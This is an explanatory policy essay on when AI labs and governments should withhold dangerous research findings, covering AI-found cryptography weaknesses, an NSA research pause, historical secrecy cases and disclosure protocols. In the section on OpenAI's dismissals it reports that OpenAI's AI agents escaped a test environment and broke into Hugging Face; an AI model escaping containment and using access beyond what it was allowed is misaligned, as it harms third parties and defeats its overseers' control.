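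Secrecy would probably have gained little time. Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had been working towards an attack on HAWK, thought in hindsight that only one modest step had been missing. A human researcher also reached similar results later that week, but that researcher may already have known that an attack existed, which would have made finding one easier.

Anthropic also showed the US government and industry its results before publishing them. It ended its July post by asking how researchers should react if a model found a weakness that attackers could use immediately. It thought universities, government and industry should all help answer that question.

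On November 30 Anthropic published several results on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the new post-quantum standards. Two weeks earlier it had shown them to members of a panel of outside cryptographers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day as the papers.

The most prominent result was a method for attacking certain lattices with a quantum computer. When the number of blocks in the lattice is fixed, the computation the attack needs grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*), where *n* is the size of each block. This is much slower than exponential growth such as 2^*n*. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises 2^*n* from 2^256 to 2^512, but raises *n*^(log₂ *n*) only from 2^64 to 2^81.

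Those figures show only how the two kinds of growth differ. The real attack has a much larger exponent, and the panel estimated that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest standard versions, vastly more than earlier attacks need. The standards also get stronger by adding blocks while keeping *n* at 256, so the slower growth does not directly weaken them. The panel still expected someone to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, but to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and build systems that let them replace a broken scheme quickly.

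*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concluded that the attack did not break lattice-based cryptography. Ryan works for an outside security firm and could check this within a day because the papers were public. Publishing gave attackers a starting point for a better method. But governments are telling everyone to adopt lattice-based standards, and a flaw is much easier to deal with if it is found before the switch is finished.

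### The weaknesses that stay secret

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models.

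| | HAWK attack | Lattice papers | Weaknesses announced in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relies on the system | nobody | organisations adopting the new standards | users of some current cryptography |
| Who heard first | designers, US government, industry | outside cryptographers, US government | US government |
| What the public got | the method and working code | the method and proofs | news that weaknesses exist |
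| Who can check it | anyone | anyone with the expertise | people the companies or government brief |

Anthropic had fewer reasons to publish as the danger to existing users grew. This fits the general rule that withholding makes more sense when no quick fix exists, since no single vendor could quickly fix the December weaknesses.

The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check the statement that the companies reported the weaknesses promptly, or tell whether any of the work took place after the government asked for a pause. Outsiders also don't know whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If both companies did, that would be strong evidence that others could find them too.

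### Who paused, and when

The fullest account is a Reuters story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei gave a similar account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) but was unsure whether every company had complied.

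| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Companies and officials begin private talks about AI and encryption | unnamed sources |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography work on hold | one unnamed source |
| November | Google's cryptography research nearly stops | two unnamed sources |
| November 30 | The Information reports a recent pause at OpenAI | press report |
| December 2 | US agencies issue public warnings | official |
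| December 3 | NIST promises a faster timetable for retiring old standards | official |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | company statement |
| December 6 | Reuters reports the NSA's proposed rules | two unnamed sources |

The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming government control of the work. On a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies do this research and who sees the results.

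Accounts disagree about how far the NSA went. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the agency shut the research down. Reuters reported a request, which a company can formally refuse. A company that sells to the government or needs its goodwill may not feel free to refuse, but a request is still not a legal order, and nobody has produced such an order.

The scope of the pause is also unclear. Anthropic published its lattice papers in late November, more than a month after it had reportedly stopped, so the pause may apply only to new work, or only to cryptography now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI also say they test models for code-breaking ability to learn what the models can do before release. If they have stopped those tests too, they could release a model without knowing that it can break important cryptography.

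### The warnings of December 2

On December 2 the NSA told owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. These owners and suppliers already faced a January 1 deadline under NSA rules, according to Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Also on December 2, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The three bodies did not think recent advances posed "an immediate and widespread threat".

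The two messages are compatible, since people should start early on an upgrade that takes years even if nobody can break their systems yet. But a reader who saw only one message could easily have come away terrified or unconcerned.

The NSA's technical guidance added to the uncertainty. According to Matishak and Martin, the agency told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. None of those methods is currently approved for national security systems, so the NSA may have listed them for reasons unrelated to the new findings. For systems that cannot yet switch, the agency suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

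### What partial disclosure cost

Confusion began before the official warnings. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, recounts that *Nature* published speculation about a devastating breakthrough on November 26, four days before the lattice papers appeared. A new website for the review panel then promised a statement, and people took the existence of a calm expert panel as a sign of disaster. Knodel advised waiting for the disclosure. That worked for the lattice papers because the panel's assessment arrived with them, but people waiting for details of the other weaknesses don't know when to expect them.

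After December 2, people with some knowledge of the matter gave conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

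NIST, which sets civilian standards, did not name any algorithms. When it said it was confident in the post-quantum standards, it referred to the research Anthropic had reported, and Soghoian takes this to mean the published lattice work. Soghoian also understands that the experts who know the secret findings have promised not to discuss them. That promise may prevent the people best able to correct a false rumour from doing so.

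Other experts tried to work out what had been discovered. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that it might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source had described one such curve as "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed any of this. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption.

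Withholding the names of the affected algorithms therefore helps less than it first seems. If the guesses are right, capable attackers already know where to look, and if not, some defenders may upgrade the wrong systems first. Naming the algorithms would still confirm a rumour for attackers, which might be serious for the most widely used systems. But the government could have said which kinds of system to replace first without revealing any method.

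The announcement also did more immediate harm. According to Reuters, it triggered a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Investors who sold may have been right, since upgrading a cryptocurrency requires many separate people to cooperate, but they had to decide without knowing whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online fears that banks and much of the internet were only days or weeks from being vulnerable. Soghoian worries most that a panicked upgrade could itself take important systems offline. It would be like the effort to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning.

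Partial disclosure did bring some benefits. Google and Mozilla brought forward their upgrades, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved theirs from several years away to the first half of 2027. Under complete secrecy, they would have had no public reason to hurry, and other organisations might not have learned of the danger.

### The rules under consideration

The NSA has shared proposed rules with the companies, according to the Reuters sources. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant finding first. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

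Companies could probably apply the limits on customers soonest. Anthropic and OpenAI already say they are strengthening safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography. But a safeguard that blocks an attacker may also block someone testing a new cipher, so vetted researchers would need another way to use the models.

Requiring AI companies to give the government a first look at any weakness they find would make mandatory what Anthropic and OpenAI say they did voluntarily. The government could then repair its most sensitive systems before the weakness becomes public. But the NSA could also exploit the weakness until everyone else upgrades, and it has damaged trust in this area before. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, notes that documents leaked in 2013 showed the agency had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST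 later withdrew the standard.

Requiring security clearances would do the most to keep findings inside a small group, but it would also exclude the most people. American AI companies employ experts from around the world, and one Reuters source said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if officials classified it. Governments often require clearances for secret projects they fund, but they have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Reuters thought a clearance requirement would be the tightest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

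Castro, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave Americans more exposed. One of Castro's examples is the Clipper chip, a device the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 that would have let the government hold keys to encrypted communications. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. This is good evidence for letting outsiders test systems before people depend on them, but weaker evidence for publishing every attack on a system already in use, because there was no worldwide network of Clipper chips to replace.

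Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) makes a more careful case for openness. Goldwasser, a cryptographer, accepts that researchers may need to delay disclosure while others assess a threat and prepare defences. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because people can trust a cryptographic system only after it has survived serious attempts to break it. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also cofounded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

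Her distinction addresses most of the arguments for a pause, but not the fear of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials worry that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Delaying publication would not prevent such a theft.

### How much time a pause gains

In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a pause keeps anyone from stealing a finished attack, but points out that the companies are still training better models, and a thief who took one could ask it to find the attack. Mowshowitz thinks the pause could gain between a few months and a year or two of time, and would accept it if the consequences of broken encryption were bad enough.

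That might be long enough for Anthropic and OpenAI to finish upgrading their own systems, but it is far too short for agencies with a 2035 deadline, unless they move much faster. The pause also does nothing about the weaknesses already found.

Rivals may also catch up. If they reach the same level of ability some months after the American companies, then:

warning time = rivals' delay − length of the pause

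The warning time is how long the American companies would have to find any remaining weaknesses and alert people before their rivals could find those weaknesses. One of the Reuters sources said Chinese models were only 90 days behind by some estimates. The cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter expects open-weight Chinese models to make the same discoveries within six to nine months, and Mowshowitz expects it to take about 12. Anthropic had reportedly lost nearly two months by early December, which left it about one month of warning time on the shortest estimate and about ten on Mowshowitz's.

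These estimates mostly concern general ability, and a rival with an equally good model might not spend as much on breaking codes. A theft could also eliminate the delay. If the pause made a theft less likely, it might preserve more warning time than it used up. That depends largely on how well the companies protect their findings, which outsiders have no good way to judge.

Soghoian told Reuters that the policy would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Mowshowitz replies that governments have restricted some mathematics for decades. Both are partly right, because a government can stop a few companies from doing expensive research within its borders, but not foreigners who have the computing power to do the same calculation. Anthropic needed only about $100,000 of computing for the HAWK attack, so cost is not much of a barrier.

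As of December 7, there was no public evidence that the pause had prevented a theft or that a rival had found the same weaknesses. Either could happen without the public knowing, since a foreign intelligence agency that broke a widely used cipher would want to keep it secret so it could go on reading messages. Nobody outside government knows whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses, a question Soghoian considers central. There was no announced date or condition for ending the pause. By then, industry and independent experts were publicly opposing the proposed controls, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026).

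### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA had tried a milder approach before. In the 1970s university researchers began publishing strong cryptography, and the agency's director, Bobby Inman, feared that some of it would help foreign governments. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. Authors could choose whether to submit a paper and whether to follow the agency's advice. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In 1978 the government had briefly placed a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device.

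That system let researchers study whatever they liked and asked them only to consider carefully whether to publish. The reported pause of 2026 stops the research itself, and the proposed rules would determine who may resume it. The earlier system also dealt with finished papers, so the NSA could point to particular passages and authors could argue back, whereas an AI company that stops work in advance has nothing specific to dispute.

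The voluntary system depended heavily on who employed the author. In 1989 the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who worked at Xerox, wrote a paper describing new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. The agency's task is easier in 2026 because it has to persuade only a few companies and can ask them before there is a paper to leak. That advantage will last only while those companies have the best models.

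## Who should decide, and under what rules?

Xerox agreed in 1989 to keep Ralph Merkle's paper private, but someone with a copy disagreed and released it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) explains how this can happen even when everyone means well. If several people can each release something alone, whether it gets released depends on whoever is most optimistic about it.

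Suppose ten research groups have found the same harmful result, and any of them can publish it. Each group is careful and has only a 10 percent chance of misjudging the result as safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group publishes is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or about 65 percent. With 20 groups it is 88 percent.

Giving every group a veto produces the opposite error. Suppose the result is safe and useful, but all ten groups must agree before anyone publishes it, and each has a 10 percent chance of misjudging it as dangerous. There is then a 65 percent chance that at least one group blocks publication. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it.

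Rules between these extremes do much better:

| Approvals needed, out of ten | Chance that a harmful result gets out | Chance that a good result stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | almost none |
| 3 | 7% | almost none |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 10 | almost none | 65% |

Those figures are too optimistic, because people in the same field read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten groups always erred together, the chance of a wrong decision would be 10 percent under every rule in the table. A second opinion from someone with a different background is therefore more useful than several from close colleagues.

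The groups could also talk to one another, but they may not know who else has the result, and asking around could reveal it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone who cannot consult the others should imagine being the most optimistic member of the group, and demand a larger expected benefit before acting. Failing that, they say people should "comply in action, defy in thought" by deferring to the group or to an existing institution even if they still disagree with it.

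*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the unilateralist's curse assumes people act on their first impressions. If 15 researchers do so, and each is right 75 percent of the time, a harmful paper has a 99 percent chance of being published. Fully rational researchers would realise that their choice matters only if everyone else has stayed silent, which suggests the paper is harmful. Under the post's assumptions, a researcher who favours publication should then go ahead only about 15 percent of the time. By its formulas, that cuts the chance of publishing a harmful paper to about 43 percent, but leaves a good paper unpublished 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time, so even fully rational people do far better by voting than by guessing what the others think.

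The historical evidence for deferring to others is weaker than the mathematical argument for it. A critical post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, quotes a passage conceding this from the 2016 version of the paper on the curse. Groups can be wrong too, and the scientists Kempner interviewed described peer pressure stopping good research. Deference makes most sense when the release is irreversible and the group has considered the question.

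### The secret of fission

Nuclear physicists faced this problem at the start of 1939, when they had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released spare neutrons, these could split more nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. He asked colleagues not to publish such results in journals, where German scientists would read them.

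Enrico Fermi, working on the same question at Columbia University, wanted to publish but gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, which is the kind of deference Bostrom and colleagues later recommended. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, refused to withhold his team's results. The team reported in March that fission releases neutrons and in April published an estimate of how many. He told the Americans that their proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press already knew of related work. The Americans then published their results too.

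Within days of the April paper, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives. Germany might well have started its project without the paper, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission. Joliot-Curie was not reckless to publish, because he had good reason to doubt that every laboratory would keep quiet. Those that did would have lost the credit without keeping much secret.

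A second attempt in 1940 went better. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee that reviewed uranium papers for American journals and asked authors to withhold the sensitive ones. The journals could record when a paper arrived and print it after the war, so its authors kept their claim to the discovery. By then the war had also given physicists in the Allied countries a much stronger reason to cooperate.

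One result they withheld was Fermi's finding that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. German physicists got this measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which was scarce, though historians disagree about how much the mistake delayed them. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that fission papers had disappeared from Western journals, guessed why, and urged Stalin to build a bomb.

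The 1940 system depended on a few journals that nearly every physicist used. An AI researcher can post a paper online in minutes, so an agreement among editors would no longer be enough.

### Comparing the candidates

| Who decides | Expertise | Conflicts of interest | Reach | Speed | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | best on the result, often weak on misuse | want credit and a publication | their own work | immediate | colleagues and employers |
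| Companies | strong, with private data | sales, rivals and reputation | their own staff and models | days | owners, and regulators in part |
| Journals and conferences | strong on the science | want important papers | only what authors submit | weeks or months | readers and scientific societies |
| Independent gatekeepers | depends on whom they recruit | few, unless industry pays them | whoever agrees to use them | fast once they exist | funders and their own rules |
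| Governments | strong on threats, uneven on science | may want to use the finding | everyone in the country | fast in a crisis, slow to write rules | courts and voters, less so for secret agencies |
| International bodies | can draw on many countries | rivalry between members | widest, but mostly advisory | slowest | member governments |

Every party in the table has a serious weakness, but the weaknesses differ, so some of these parties can check one another. For example, a company can restrict access to a finding within an hour, but it shouldn't be the only one to decide a year later that the finding stays restricted.

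### Researchers, companies and journals

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with universities and civil society groups, has published six recommendations on releasing AI research. They are for researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals, and include considering a project's consequences earlier and giving risky papers a separate review.

It also describes what goes wrong when only some people change their habits. One company delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar product without any. A conference rejects a paper because the authors held back their data. A funder has already made full publication a condition of the grant. A researcher who stays silent gets no credit, because there is nowhere to register a discovery without publishing it. Breit's committee dealt with that problem in 1940, and a cryptographic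 hash of the paper would serve much the same purpose today.

Internal reviews could catch many dangers early, but Partnership on AI warns that people avoid cumbersome reviews and that small organisations may be unable to afford them. It suggests a shared pool of outside experts, including social scientists and people from affected communities, who would advise under confidentiality agreements. This would help a university group that has nobody to ask, but it would do less about a company that wants a particular answer, because the company could ignore the advice.

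Companies also decide under pressure from investors, though regulators can reduce that pressure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI when they let it restructure as a public benefit corporation. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), one of them requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. The wording is strong, but the rule applies only if a decision counts as one about safety or security, and outsiders rarely see how the directors reached it.

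Conferences have some power over academics, who need publications to build a career. In 2020 the AI conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the possible harm from their work. But company researchers don't need to publish at conferences. Sharma and colleagues propose that preprint sites ask authors to declare hazardous content, and that journals keep abstracts open but show detailed methods only to researchers who have proved their identity. Someone would have to run those identity checks, and journal editors had nobody to do this in 2012, when the NSABB reversed its advice on the bird flu papers.

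### Independent gatekeepers

By 2025 there was a gatekeeper. That October, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers often missed the order. Before publishing, the researchers had told the software's makers and spent months helping them fix it. The repaired software still missed about 3 percent of the sequences judged most likely to work.

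The paper left out the most hazardous data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds that material and decides who may see it after checking who the applicants are, where they work and what they want it for. It sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Microsoft funded the service, and the arrangement provides for lifting the restrictions later and for handing the material over if IBBIS closes.

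This is better than leaving the decision to Microsoft, which also develops such tools, or to *Science*, which has no staff for the job. IBBIS also works across borders, which would be hard for a national agency. Its independence will matter most for awkward requests, such as one from a scientist who wants to show that the repair doesn't work, or from a qualified laboratory in a country that Western governments distrust.

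A gatekeeper can also control access to the data that models learn from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The higher levels range from general data on certain viruses to data showing which changes make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. At the lower restricted levels, researchers would need an approved account. At the top two, they would work inside a secure computing environment, bringing their code to the data and taking out only results that someone has checked.

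Some evidence suggests that this would work. Developers of two biological AI models left certain viral data out of training, and the models then did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Several of the researchers behind the proposal later trained one of the models on such data, and it improved. The proposal covers only newly created data, since data that is already public can't be withdrawn. It would also lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak, which answers one of the main objections to withholding the H5N1 papers.

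Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules. They want it to be neutral, meaning neither hostile to scientists nor made up of the people who fund them. They also want its rules to bind private laboratories, which conditions on public funding mostly don't reach. They criticise older policies for asking scientists what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, because people answer that question differently. But their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase, and they leave the Board to turn those definitions into lists of viruses, data types and quantities. Researchers would still classify their own projects first, but a committee would check each classification before it took effect.

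Restricting access to training data is less promising for AI in general than for biology. A few specialised laboratories produce most new data on how viruses behave, but the text from which models learn to program, and so to hack, is all over the internet.

### Governments and international bodies

Someone who finds a software flaw can warn whoever maintains the software. Partnership on AI points out that for many AI capabilities, such as making convincing fake videos, it is unclear whom to warn.

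In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose a US government coordinator to receive reports of dangerous capabilities from developers and outside researchers. Some reports would be required by law and others would be voluntary. The coordinator would sort them and pass the important ones to the agencies and companies able to respond, ideally well before the public heard about them. Each kind of danger, such as model deception, would have a lead agency responsible for reports about it.

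Experts repeatedly complained in interviews that definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Vague definitions can lead to too many reports as well as too few, because a company that fears punishment for not reporting may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator. A 2023 executive order imposed a reporting duty, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which is a good argument for putting such a duty in a law.

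In one of their imagined cases, a developer finds a hacking ability before release and works with the government to use it for defence. Project Glasswing looked much like that two years later, except that Anthropic chose most of the defenders itself. A coordinator could have included more small hospitals and volunteer programmers, who have less to offer a company as customers.

The choice of agency matters. In the cryptography case, companies dealt largely with the NSA, which has a professional interest in keeping some weaknesses unrepaired. A coordinator whose only job is defence would have less reason to withhold a report. It would still need to consult intelligence agencies, which may know whether an adversary already has the finding, but they should not make the final decision about telling the public.

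A national coordinator covers only its own country. Sharma and colleagues cite a count that found fewer than 25 countries with a formal system for overseeing dual-use research in biology. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that even their data levels will work in the long run only if every country with major laboratories adopts similar rules. If an international body had to approve each decision, the process would be slow and any member could veto a decision. The body would be more useful for agreeing on common definitions and on a way to warn other countries when a weakness affects them too.

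### What the law lets companies leave out

Recent laws require AI companies to publish some safety information but let them redact parts of it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact these to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction.

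The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 let developers redact their published safety plans to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy and information that other laws control. State officials could see a copy with only the redactions that federal law requires. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

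The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. The EU's AI Office receives much fuller versions.

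All three rules let companies redact text for commercial secrecy as well as safety, so readers can't tell which reason applies unless the company explains each redaction. California's rule handles this best, but it would be stronger if companies had to label each redaction as commercial or safety-related, and if an official regularly compared a sample of the redacted passages with the explanations.

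These laws govern safety documents, not research findings in general. They would not have required Anthropic to publish its attack on HAWK, or to say anything about the weaknesses it found later. For most findings outside those documents, the company follows its own policy.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company's policy also determines what its employees may tell outsiders. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 8 they published a letter they had sent to the company's leadership. OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

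The dispute involves METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own AI agents had carried out the break-in after escaping from a test environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details.

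Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that how the company had talked about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

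OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. ABC News reports that it did not explain more specifically what the three had done.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing sincere safety work. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in such rules. If any employee who disagreed with a decision to withhold something could release it, the most optimistic employee would decide for everyone, and the company could not keep dangerous findings secret. But OpenAI had invited METR to find out what had gone wrong. If the company alone decides afterwards which conversations went too far, its staff will tell investigators as little as possible.

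Nobody outside can tell who was right without knowing what information passed to METR. An outside reviewer who could see the messages and the policy might be able to judge, and could publish a finding without revealing the information. SB 53 gives only limited help in such a dispute. It protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but it doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic both now have evaluators working inside the company, so their agreements should specify in advance what staff may tell the evaluators and who settles a disagreement.

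### A protocol for withholding

Navaie published a procedure in July 2026 for deciding when researchers may withhold something. Each decision would go to a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer independent of the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the subject is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but it would still need a named outsider for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. If people will rely on the claim to release a model or make policy, the decision would go to a standing body that keeps minutes.

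The committee has to complete and sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how likely that is, and how much harm it would do
- whether removing details, publishing only totals or limiting access would be enough
- which level of disclosure applies
- when, or under what condition, someone will look at the decision again

The levels of disclosure are full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access and delayed release. An incomplete form counts as a reason to refuse the requested restriction. A public log records the level, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the names of the people who signed, so that specific people have to defend the decision.

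Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works. Navaie tested a related scoring system on eight published papers, but only to see whether two people would give a paper similar scores. The committees have not been tried. Navaie calls the wider scheme a well-specified proposal that still needs validation.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are a hard case. The procedure was written for alignment research, but the questions on its form still apply. Foreign intelligence agencies and skilled criminals would be most able to misuse the findings, and might read private messages or forge signatures. The possible harm is very large, though officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Redaction would protect little, since experts could work out where to look from just the name of an algorithm. The remaining option is controlled access for the people who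 have to repair the systems, followed by delayed release.

The committee could set its review for June 30, 2027, because both companies plan to finish their own upgrades in the first half of that year. It should meet sooner if someone else finds the weaknesses or an attack becomes known.

The companies had already announced that the findings exist and given a general reason for secrecy. The log would have added who made the decision, whether anyone independent agreed, and when they would reconsider it. Disclosing the independent view and the reconsideration date would give an attacker almost no help, and everyone else would have known how long to wait. Publishing names is riskier because foreign spies could target the reviewers. In a case like this, it would be reasonable to give the names to a court or a legislative committee and publish only the reviewers' institutions.

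The test also exposes some gaps. The procedure has no deadline for the first decision, and a company that finds a dangerous weakness can't leave it unprotected until three people are free to meet. The company should be able to impose a temporary hold of perhaps two weeks while the committee assembles. The lead researcher also has a vote on the result, although researchers who want to publish have an interest in the outcome, as do companies that want secrecy. The researcher should explain the work to the committee, then leave and not vote.

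A government can also overrule the arrangement. If US officials classify the findings, no committee can release them, and any outside member would need a security clearance. The committee could still record its objection, but this would put little pressure on anyone because the objection would be secret.

### Expiry dates and appeals

Keeping a finding secret becomes less useful over time, partly because people leak it. Suppose ten organisations hold a finding and each has an independent 5 percent chance a year of letting it out. The chance that it is still secret is about 60 percent after one year (0.95^10) and 36 percent after two. By then the restriction may be keeping the finding mainly from people who obey the rules.

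Partnership on AI distinguishes several ways to decide when to stop withholding research. Researchers can announce a release date in advance, wait for an event such as a rival's publication, or promise only to reconsider on a certain date. Waiting for an event is the easiest to abuse, because the people who benefit from secrecy often decide whether the event has happened.

Under Navaie's procedure, a restriction stays in force after its review date, though anyone may then challenge it. For most AI findings, it would be better to publish on that date unless the committee signs a renewal and publishes its reason. But findings that could contribute to mass casualties and have no defence in sight should stay secret until someone decides to release them, so that a forgotten meeting doesn't lead to their publication.

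Outsiders could also appeal at any time, on the grounds that a restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent or that the review date has passed. A second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would decide the appeal. A wholly new committee would be safer, since returning members would be reviewing their own decision. In the December case, a hospital could use an appeal to ask which systems it should replace first.

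Appeals are of little use if they take too long. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the NIH committees controlling access to human genetic data sometimes take months to decide on a request, and that scientists then find it difficult or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and an independent body to hear appeals. A security researcher asking to test a repair may need an answer within days, much sooner than a historian would.

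Navaie's procedure allows appeals only against secrecy, so nobody can use it to stop a publication they think is dangerous. Such an objection is useful only before the release, so for the most hazardous findings, researchers could notify an independent reviewer a few weeks before they publish. The reviewer could then ask for one short delay and a second opinion. If reviewers could repeat the request indefinitely, they would in effect have a veto, and one overcautious reviewer could keep a useful finding from everyone.
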